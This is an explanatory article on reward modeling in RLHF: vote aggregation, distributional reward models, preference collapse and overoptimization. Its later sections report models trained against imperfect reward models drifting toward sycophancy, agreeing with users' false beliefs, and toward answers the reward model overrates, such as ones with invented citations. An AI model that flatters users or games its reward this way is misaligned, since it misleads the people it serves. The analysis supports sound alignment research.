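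The weighted sum's errors also limit what it can explain. It failed to predict about 18 percent of each AI judge's choices. If two judges had identical weights, agreed on every attribute and each departed from the weighted sum independently 18 percent of the time, they would disagree on about 30 percent of pairs. The actual rate across all 21 judges was 26 percent, so some departures must be common to several judges, perhaps because they respond to an attribute missing from the list, or because an attribute matters more for some prompts than for others. But the unexplained part is large enough that much of the disagreement could come from something other than different weights.

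## What a single score learns from people who disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, even if the people who judged it wanted different things. Developers rarely choose a rule for combining those people's views, but fitting the Bradley–Terry formula in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda promoted in the 18th century. Under this rule, which of two answers scores higher can depend on which other answers people compared.

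### One model for four kinds of disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe disagreement with a single model. A person values answer a at u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, meaning anything that affects the choice but that the reward model doesn't see. The person picks the answer with the higher value, or flips a coin if the values are equal. The data then show only how often each answer wins as z varies:

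P(a beats b) = share of cases in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share of ties

The same formula fits four explanations of why people disagree, and the meaning of z depends on the explanation. Under pluralism, z is the annotator's identity. Under noise, z is a set of random errors, one for each answer, that a person adds to fixed values. If objectives conflict, z can be the objective the annotator put first, and if the prompt leaves something out, z can be the user the annotator pictured.

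Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users have well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. A reward model that pools everyone's choices will give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. This helps most users slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

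### The Borda count

The paper's main theorem is that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives:

Borda(a) = average of P(a beats b) over the other answers b

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it actually gets, raising that answer's score improves the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual average win rates must therefore match:

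Borda(a) = average of sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)) over the other answers b

The right side increases with r(a), so an answer with a higher Borda count also has a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this equation in 1929 in a paper on tournament results.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random, and a model that can give every answer any score. Real reward models have few labels per pair and compute all their scores from shared parameters. Sharing parameters lets a model score answers it has never seen, but it can also make the theorem's conclusion fail. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up fixed features of an answer, can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. The proof uses a constructed case, so it doesn't show that such reversals are common. *The Representation-Rationalizability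 Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that giving some comparisons more weight can prevent them.

### An example with three answers

Suppose 60 percent of people value answers A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the other 40 percent value them at 0, 1 and 0.1. Given any two answers, each person picks the one they value more.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60 percent of people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
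| Value to 40 percent of people | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average value | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Borda count when people compare only A and B | 0.6 | 0.4 | — |
| Borda count when people compare all three | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If people compare only A and B, 60 percent choose A, so it gets the higher score. B has the higher average value, because the majority likes it almost as much as A, while the minority gets no value from A. If people also compare A and B with C, everyone prefers B to C, but only 60 percent prefer A to C. B then gets the highest score, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

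The learned target therefore depends on which answers the developer had people compare. If the developer draws candidates at random from a pool, B ranks above A only when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models often write many near-copies of the same answer. Adding three paraphrases of A to the original three answers would cut C's share from a third to a sixth, and A would rank first again. One proposed remedy is to give less weight to answers with many close neighbors, but the developer has to decide what counts as close.

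Data cleaning can also change the winner. Many developers reduce several labels on a pair to a majority vote before training. Halpern and colleagues note that the model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. A beats both B and C by majority, so it comes first. Annotators who favor A could also put it first by lying, a risk that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If just over a third of them claimed to prefer C to B, B would fall behind A.

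Even with unlimited data, the fitted score can fall short of the accuracy ceiling. When all three pairs are equally common, the best predictor picks A over B, A over C and B over C, and is right 73 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A and is right only 67 percent of the time. Two people would agree on these pairs 68 percent of the time, which is close to the model's accuracy, so a developer might conclude that the model had learned all it could.

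Whether B should win is a separate question. The Borda count favors answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others reject, which critics say rewards blandness. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins with 7 points to blue's 6, although three of the five people like blue best. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but red is everyone's first or second choice, and a developer might reasonably want a compromise.

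### When the pooled score is right

These problems don't arise if everyone shares the same values and their choices vary only as the Bradley–Terry formula describes. Each label then measures the same quantity, whoever gives it, so pooling the labels is right. With enough labels, the fitted gaps between scores approach the true gaps, and comparing A and B with a third answer doesn't change the gap between A and B.

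Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking is also right under a wider range of conditions. The score orders answers by their average value if the hidden context adds independent errors with the same distribution for every answer, as long as that distribution isn't too unusual. A bell curve qualifies. In the three-answer example, the errors don't have the same distribution, because people's values for A range from 0 to 1 and their values for B only from 0.9 to 1.

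If people share the same values and their labels differ only through Bradley–Terry noise, the odds multiply, which gives a developer a partial test of that assumption. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1. A should then beat C at odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent of the time. In the three-answer example, B always beats C, so A should too, but A wins only 60 percent of the time. A clear mismatch rules out Bradley–Terry noise around one set of values, but the cause could be either different values or another kind of noise. The test also requires many labels on several answers to the same prompt, which few preference datasets have.

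### How decisive reward models are on divisive pairs

A model that gives each answer a single score can represent an evenly split population by scoring both answers equally. Zhang and colleagues checked whether reward models do this on divisive pairs, defined the same way as the disputed pairs in their study of causes. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, using either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label. The table shows the average probability each model gave its own preferred answer on pairs held back for testing.

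| Type of pair | MultiPref, combined labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, combined labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly judged a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Divisive | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Divisive, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on divisive pairs as on pairs with an agreed winner. On HelpSteer2, they were only 2 to 4 points less confident on divisive pairs. Training on every label made the MultiPref model less confident on all pairs, but didn't help it distinguish divisive pairs from agreed ones.

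Some confidence on divisive pairs is justified, since a pair counts as divisive even if three out of four annotators prefer the same answer. But a model that had learned how people split would be much more confident on pairs where they agreed than on divisive ones. The models did detect ties to some extent, perhaps because tied answers tend to look alike. Answers that divide people often differ visibly, for instance in length, and a model may have learned that such a difference usually decides the winner.

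The Bradley–Terry formula may not be the cause of this failure. It allows a small score gap on a divisive pair, and a model trained on more than about 10,000 pairs might learn to predict one. But even a perfect Bradley–Terry model would give the same small gap to two answers that everyone likes equally and to two that people strongly disagree about.

AI judges showed the same pattern on MultiPref. A language model with a standard judging prompt picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs people disagreed on and 73.1 percent of those they agreed on. But on HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when people disagreed (57.3 percent) than when they agreed (64.6 percent).

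*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports a related weakness in a popular open reward model. For 150 pairs of answers, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on prompts with one correct answer, but only at 0.57 on prompts with several.

To improve this, the researchers had a Llama model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to score the two responses further apart when those judgments agreed more. The correlation on prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63. There were only 106 such prompts, so the gain may be due to chance. Ten judgments from one language model may also be a poor guide to how much people differ.

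### Scores with a spread

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues built two versions. One predicts the average and variance of a bell curve, and the other gives a probability to each of ten fixed scores.

Such a model can learn the spread from ordinary choices because some win rates don't fit fixed scores. In the three-answer example, A beats both B and C 60 percent of the time, although B always beats C. No single score for A can explain this, but a score that varies widely can, if it is above both B's and C's 60 percent of the time. The choices don't show whether A's value varies between people or within each person from day to day.

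Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. At first the objective wasn't really hidden, because the harmlessness pairs mostly came with prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and the model could tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite objective. They then measured how much of the predicted variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the spread around each answer:

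r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average variance around them)

| Training labels | r² with bell curves | r² with ten fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, mixed | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture without seeing which objective applied to which pair. But the researchers had created a severe conflict, and ordinary data may contain weaker ones. The two versions also gave quite different figures for the same labels, so r² isn't an absolute measure of disagreement. A developer would need to compare it with the r² from a similar dataset without the conflict.

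The spread can also make a reward model more cautious. The researchers collected pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one 25 percent of the time. The version with ten fixed scores did so 32 percent of the time when the researchers used its average score, but only 13 percent when they used the bottom 1 percent of its range. A harmful reply may be very good by one objective and very bad by the other, so its lowest plausible score is poor. The same rule would also lower the score of a harmless joke that some people love and others hate.

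Zhang and colleagues improved the bell-curve version by training it on ties and strength of preference as well as on which answer won. The model treats each answer's score as a random draw. A difference of less than 0.5 between the two scores counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training brings the predicted mix of labels closer to the mix that annotators gave.

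AUROC measured how well each model ranked divisive pairs above other pairs, where guessing would score 0.5. For ordinary models, a small gap between the two responses' scores counted as a sign of division.

| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Earlier bell-curve method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
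| Improved bell-curve method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicted spread of 1-to-5 ratings | — | — | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model on each dataset improved AUROC by about 0.16 over ordinary reward models. The resulting AUROCs, 0.615 and 0.648, are still low, and these models would often misclassify pairs people agree on as divisive. But on MultiPref, the best distributional model detected disagreement better than the Bradley–Terry model while predicting individual choices with nearly the same accuracy, so accuracy alone can't show whether a reward model can detect which pairs divide people.

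### What votes can't show about average value

The votes in the three-answer example would be the same if A had a higher average value than B. Suppose instead that the 60 percent value A, B and C at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 40 percent value them at 0, 0.2 and 0.1. Everyone ranks the answers as before, but A's average value is now 0.6 and B's is 0.14. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from such votes, even with unlimited data.

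Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the resulting loss can be. Each person in their model values every answer between 0 and 1 and chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula:

P(person picks a over b) = sigmoid(k × (u(a) − u(b)))

A larger k means more consistent choices. The measure of loss, called distortion, is the highest average value available divided by the average value that a method achieves, in the worst case. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

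D = (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

If training makes the model always choose the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score, the distortion can exceed D but not D².

| k | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
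| 10 | More than 99.9% | 5.0 | 25 |

A distortion of 2.5 means that people may get only 40 percent of the average value they could have had. This can happen when a few people care a lot and the rest hardly care. For example, with k = 5, about 9 percent of people might value one answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 91 percent value that answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.04. The minority votes for its favorite almost every time, while the majority votes against it only 55 percent of the time. The vote splits evenly, although the minority's favorite has 2.5 times the average value of any other answer.

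The loss is smaller when people are less consistent. Someone with a slight preference and a low k often votes against that preference, so the win rates contain information about how strongly people feel. When k is high, even a slight preference produces nearly the same vote every time.

These are worst cases, and the proofs don't show how close real preferences come to them. The limits in the table also don't cover training that has to keep the model near its starting point. Under that constraint, ordinary RLHF's worst-case distortion can grow exponentially with k if the answers people compared are very different from what the starting model usually writes.

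Gölz and colleagues show that Nash learning from human feedback, a method that doesn't use scores, achieves the lowest possible distortion in both settings. It looks for a mix of answers that would win, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mix. But a better worst-case guarantee doesn't ensure a better result in every case. In the original three-answer example, this method would always choose A, with an average value of 0.6, while the Bradley–Terry score favors B, with 0.94.

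More information about each annotator could reduce the loss. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences are structured. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proposes an approximate training method that uses pairs of labels from the same user. The time someone takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel.

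Even with that information, developers might not want to maximize average value. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the other half, but many would consider the first fairer. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits their influence because each person's contribution depends only on how they rank the answers, but this is also why the students who need the Pell Grant have so little effect on the score.

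## What happens when a model is pushed hard against the learned score

Training a model hard against a learned score can almost eliminate a minority's preference from its answers, even if the reward model has learned perfectly how people's preferences are split. If the reward model also makes mistakes, hard training pushes the model toward answers that the reward model overrates, and people's approval eventually falls.

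### From a 70–30 split to near certainty

On the necklace pair, 70 of 100 people picked the long answer, so the gap between the two scores is ln(70/30). Training multiplies the starting model's odds by e^(gap/β), which gives

new odds = starting odds × (70/30)^(1/β)

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, β = 1 reproduces the annotators' split. β = 0.1 raises the annotators' odds to the tenth power, or about 4,784 to 1, so the model gives the long answer 99.98 percent of the time.

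Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive the same rule in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the odds to a power between 10 and 100.

| Split among annotators | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 70–30 | 70% | 99.98% | Over 99.99% |
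| 80–20 | 80% | 99.9999% | Over 99.99% |

These figures are for scores in Bradley–Terry units. If a developer multiplied every score by ten, β would have to be ten times as large to give the same result.

A model that almost always gives the majority's preferred answer can satisfy more users overall. If 70 of 100 people prefer a long answer, a model that gives it 70 percent of the time matches a random user's preference 58 percent of the time, while one that almost always gives it does so about 70 percent of the time. But the 30 people who prefer the short answer go from getting it 30 percent of the time to almost never getting it.

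Variety also matters when a user can try again. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60 percent of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40 percent use another. If only the second technique works, a model that keeps the 60–40 split will almost certainly try it at least once in ten attempts. A model trained with β = 0.1 has only a 16 percent chance of doing so.

If the minority's choices are random errors, a sharper split can help, because it works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues built a training method that can preserve the annotators' split, but the quality of the answers fell before the model's split matched the annotators'. They suspect this was partly because the labels were noisy and a sharper split helped correct the errors.

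### The starting model's own lean

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces the term "preference collapse" for cases in which training leaves a minority's preference with almost no influence, and shows that this can happen even with a perfect reward model. A small β is one cause, and the starting model is another. When annotators prefer the long answer 70–30, training at β = 1 raises its frequency from 90 to 95 percent if the starting model already favors it. If the starting model gives it only 10 percent of the time, the same training raises this to 21 percent.

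To measure how strongly real models prefer one answer over another, Xiao and colleagues had two small language models write pairs of answers and compared the probabilities of the two texts. The models usually gave one text nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while reward models trained on human choices gave more moderate splits. The researchers suspect that length explains much of this, because every additional word lowers the probability of a text. Any particular 356-word answer is far less likely than any particular 53-word answer, even if the model usually writes long answers, so the result is weak evidence about the models' preferences.

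Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. attribute the collapse to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the goal of maximizing expected reward. The second explanation fits the arithmetic better. Xiao et al. prove that without any penalty, the best strategy is always to give the higher-scoring answer, even when people split 51–49. The penalty limits the collapse, which gets worse as the penalty weakens. But Slocum et al. have a point about the penalty's design. A single number, β, controls both how far the model moves from its starting point and how varied its answers are, so a developer who wants more movement has to accept less variety.

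### When approval starts to fall

To study overoptimization, researchers need to measure people's approval many times during training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model as a stand-in for people. The gold model labeled pairs of answers, and a second reward model, the proxy, learned from those labels. They then optimized against the proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

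At first, the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, so the first steps away from that model brought the largest gains. Beyond some distance, the gold score fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

The same pattern appears in best-of-N selection, which involves no training. A model writes N answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The divergence is usually estimated as ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,024. Increasing N from 16 to 1,024, a factor of 64, therefore raises the square root of the divergence by only about 80 percent.

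A gold model has only one set of standards, so this experiment can't show the effect of disagreement between people. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) came closer by repeating the experiment with real crowdworkers and with two kinds of simulated annotator. One was GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt. The other was a pool of 13 annotators built from three OpenAI models with different prompts, with a random 25 percent of the pool's choices reversed. It measured variability as how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others.

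| Annotators | Agreement with the majority of three people | Variability | Approval fell under hard optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66% | 0.35 | Yes |
| Pool of 13, with 25% of choices reversed | About 58% | 0.43 | Yes |
| Pool of 13, no reversals | 65% | 0.26 | No |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 65% | 0.10 | No |

The 58 percent comes from the reversals. In each row, the same kind of annotator supplied the training labels and judged the results, except that the pool judged without reversals. GPT-4 matched people's majority choice about as often as another person did, but its judgments showed none of the decline, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that far more optimization was safe.

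The random reversals mattered most. When Dubois and colleagues added them to the single GPT-4 annotator's choices, approval fell in that case too, though the effect was strongest when they combined the reversals with the 13 annotators. Random errors have this effect because a reward model trained on limited data learns some of them as if they were signs of quality. Its mistakes then stay the same while the language model trains against it, so training can push the language model toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

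This experiment shows that noise can cause overoptimization, but not how much noise people's choices contain. The researchers tried reversing 0, 17.5, 25 and 35 percent of choices, and used 25 percent because it was the lowest of these that produced a decline. The experiment also doesn't show that lasting differences between people are harmless, because the 13 simulated annotators were variations on three models and may have differed from each other much less than people do.

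People's approval peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 steps of PPO training, and at about 16 answers in best-of-N selection. With 1,024 answers, people preferred the selected answer to the reference model's 51 percent of the time, the same as with 16.

Length explains some of the early gain but probably not the later decline. Crowdworkers picked the longer of two answers 62 percent of the time, and the average answer grew from 278 characters before training to 683 after 40 steps. But by 200 steps, well past the peak, it had shrunk to 496.

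Early stopping also limits preference collapse. Dubois and colleagues set β to 0.02 for training on human choices. At that value, the exact solution would turn a 70–30 split into odds of more than a billion billion to one, but training for their best model ended long before it could reach that solution. The table of splits therefore shows where continued training leads, and a model whose training stops early may keep much more variety.

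### How noise and data limit the gain

A developer who collects more comparisons can safely optimize further, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove an upper limit on the improvement in true quality:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The proof assumes that true quality follows a bell curve.

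The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. When K is small, the model can't move far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. When K is large, the limit comes from the number of comparisons, because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and contain no information about any others. Even a developer who knew those answers perfectly could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average.

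Noise in the labels doesn't change this limit. Aouad and colleagues prove the same formula for perfectly consistent labels and for labels with Bradley–Terry noise. Noise does affect how close a developer can get to the limit with a given amount of data, but the random errors average out with enough comparisons.

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts from Arena users. They trained proxy models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on these labels, then used them to select among 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. In one version, noise reversed 33.6 percent of the labels.

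For the smallest proxy, the highest gold score that selection reached followed the square root of ln M closely, with an R² of 0.992 without noise and 0.951 with it, where 1 is a perfect fit. A straight line in M fitted much worse, at 0.571 and 0.537. The experiment couldn't distinguish the square root of ln M from plain ln M for this proxy, but both imply slow growth. Increasing the data 500 times, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the square root of ln M by only 40 percent.

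The formula suggests increasing K roughly in line with ln(pM). For best-of-N selection, this means N should grow in proportion to M, so a developer with half as many comparisons should sample about half as many answers.

It also helps explain the AlpacaFarm result. Reversing a quarter of the labels halves the average preference they show, so a developer needs about four times as many labels to measure a slight preference equally well. If the noise has the same effect as cutting 10,000 comparisons to 2,500, the best achievable gain falls by about 8 percent, but the best number of answers to sample falls by three quarters. A developer who ignored the noise would lose more from optimizing too hard than from the noise itself.

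Random error is the only source of disagreement in these experiments. Every label came from the same gold model, with or without such errors, so there were no differences in what annotators wanted and no bias that affected the labels as a group. Aouad and colleagues also selected among sampled answers instead of training a language model, and they leave tests with human preferences to future work.

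### Accuracy and the quality of the trained model

A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better language model. Accuracy tests use ordinary pairs of answers, but optimization pushes the language model toward the answers with the highest scores, which may be rare in those tests. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that a reward model can have low error by one common measure and high error by another. Pairwise error is how often the model puts two answers in the wrong order, and squared error measures how far its scores are from the true values. If a reward model doubles every true score, it has no pairwise error but may have a large squared error.

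Conversely, a reward model can misorder many pairs without harming best-of-N selection. Suppose one answer in ten is excellent and the other nine are almost equally poor. If the model's scores are all off by a tiny random amount, its squared error will be tiny, but it will often misorder the poor answers. In Sriraman and Block's construction, it gets at least 20 percent of all pairs wrong yet still scores the excellent answers above the poor ones.

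By contrast, a reward model that misorders very few pairs can cause serious harm if its errors favor the same kind of answer. One hypothetical reward model adds an independent error to the true quality of every answer, as large on average as the real differences between answers, and orders 75 percent of pairs correctly. A second is perfect except that it always gives the top score to the one answer in 100 that contains an impressive-looking feature, such as an invented citation. If these answers are only average in quality, the second model orders 99 percent of pairs correctly.

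| Answers sampled | Gain with large independent errors | Gain with a small shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.00 |

The gains are in standard deviations of true quality. True quality and the independent errors both follow bell curves. With the 75 percent model, more sampling always helps. An answer needs both high quality and an error in its favor to come first, so the winner is usually good. The 99 percent model does better with small samples, but the chance that a sample includes an answer with the overrated feature is 63 percent for 100 answers and close to 100 percent for 1,000.

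Independent errors can also cause trouble if a few of them are enormous, because the highest-scoring answer will then usually be the one with the largest error. More data and averaging over several reward models would reduce independent errors, but neither would remove an error that every annotator makes.

Sriraman and Block prove a general version of this result. Best-of-N selection can make any answer at most N times as likely as before, so the harm from a reward model's mistakes is at most roughly proportional to N times its pairwise error. They also show that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to the best possible method when the developer's goal is a high win rate. A small pairwise error does not give the same assurance about the average value of the answers.

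Developers can't tell from measured accuracy how large that error is when people disagree. If annotators agree on 70 percent of pairs, a reward model with 70 percent accuracy may match the majority on every pair or differ from it on about 18 percent of them, depending on how the votes are spread. A model that differs from the majority that often is much riskier to optimize against than one that never does.

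AlpacaFarm offers some evidence that the direction of errors matters in practice. Dubois and colleagues trained models with PPO on three sets of labels and had people compare the results with answers from an OpenAI model:

| Source of the training labels | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
| GPT-4, single prompt | 50% |
| Pool of 13, with 25% of choices reversed | 43% |
| No preference training | 44% |

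Crowdworkers were much less consistent than GPT-4, but their labels produced the better model. Their errors probably canceled out to some extent, while GPT-4 consistently favored some answers that people didn't. The 5-point difference is only about twice its standard error, and the crowdworkers' labels had the advantage of reflecting the standards that people later used to judge the models. The pool's labels were noisy and also departed from people's majority choices, and training on them brought no improvement.

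### Sycophancy as a shared bias

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic, meaning it tended to agree with users even when they were wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) cites OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. We can't tell from one incident how much each part of the training contributed, but the paper shows how a slight preference for agreement could have a large effect.

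The first step is to treat the reward model as fixed and ask when training against it makes agreement more common. For weak optimization, the change is approximately

change in agreement ≈ a × (1 − a) × (reward gap) / β

where a is how often the starting model agrees with a user's false belief, and the reward gap is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. A positive gap makes agreement more common. The factor a × (1 − a) is close to zero for a model that almost always corrects the user, so such a model is largely protected while optimization stays weak.

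Imagine a model that agrees with false beliefs 20 percent of the time, and annotators who prefer agreeing answers 55 percent of the time. The reward gap is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If all answers of each kind get the same score, the exact solution gives these rates:

| β | Agreement if it starts at 20% | Agreement if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 36% |

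If annotators have no preference for agreement but often choose at random, then with enough data the gap is zero, and the rate stays where it started at any β. A slight lean shared by most annotators can therefore change a model's behavior more than a lot of random disagreement, although the lean would hardly affect how often annotators choose the same answer. Two people who each pick the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time make the same choice 50.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for two people who choose at random.

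Strong optimization can reverse the effect of weak optimization because strong optimization depends on the highest scores instead of the average. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.2, while 1 percent of agreeing answers score 1 and the rest score 0. Correcting answers have the higher average score, so training at β = 1 lowers agreement from 20 to 17 percent. At β = 0.1, the rare high-scoring answers raise agreement to 88 percent. A developer who tested only the lightly trained model would wrongly expect more training to reduce agreement further.

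Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in public reward models. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example by suggesting a wrong answer or challenging a correct one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

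The reward models thus favored correction on most prompts. To test the effect of optimization, the researchers divided the prompts by which kind of answer scored higher and applied best-of-N selection to another model's answers. As N grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it scored higher and less common on the rest. This result is partly built into the test, since a reward model tends to select the kind of answer it scores higher. But it shows that the score gap measured on answers written to order also predicts how selection affects answers written without such instructions. The model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before.

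The researchers trace the gap to comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the average log odds in these comparisons favor agreement, a reward model that fits people's choices perfectly will favor it too. Such a model could reach the accuracy ceiling and still make a language model more sycophantic. Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons without the average favoring it, because a few overwhelming preferences for correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

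Annotators may favor agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the effect of shared mistakes is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as users of chat products do. If so, having someone else judge the answers should reduce sycophancy, but they haven't tested this.

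## How hard to optimize under each explanation

A developer who knows only that 70 of 100 people picked the long answer to the necklace question can't tell how hard to train toward it. If the other 30 were careless, a model that almost always gives the long answer serves everyone. If they like short answers, or pictured a user in a hurry, the same model regularly gives people an answer they don't want.

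### If the disagreement is noise

If everyone would, on reflection, prefer the long answer, hard optimization does not override a minority's preferences. The remaining risk is that training favors answers the reward model scores too high by chance. A developer should therefore collect repeated judgments, lower the scores that rest on little evidence, and reduce β as evidence accumulates.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for how much to lower a score:

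penalized score = average score − variance / (2β)

The variance measures uncertainty in the reward model's score, for instance how much the scores from several separately trained reward models differ for the same answer. The researchers use the same β that sets the KL penalty, so harder optimization brings a larger deduction. They do this for simplicity, and a developer could set the penalty and the deduction separately.

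If the short answer's score is well established and the developer estimates the long answer's lead of 0.85 from labels on this pair alone, the variance of that estimate is about 1 / (0.21 × number of labels).

| Labels on the pair | Lead after the deduction, β = 1 | Lead after the deduction, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | −1.53 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

With ten labels, a developer training at β = 0.1 would steer the model away from the long answer, because its higher score might be luck. With ten times as many labels, the developer could use a β ten times smaller and the deduction for uncertainty would be the same. If both scores were equally uncertain, the deductions would cancel and the ranking wouldn't change.

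The rule is exact only when the uncertainty follows a bell curve. If eight of ten reward models score an answer 1 and two score it 0, the rule gives −0.09 at β = 0.1, which is lower than any of the ten scores. The full expression, −β × log(average of e^(−score/β)), gives 0.16.

Any such rule needs a good estimate of the uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to get one. Each produces a score r and an uncertainty u. A cautious developer can then compute a lower bound, r − c × u, where a larger c means more caution. If each necklace score could be off by 0.6, the true gap would be anywhere from −0.35 to 2.05, and between 41 and 89 percent of people would pick the long answer.

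*RewardUQ* found that no method of estimating uncertainty was consistently best across three training datasets and models of different sizes. The starting model often mattered more than the method. Methods that add a small component to a fixed language model did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. The paper doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models.

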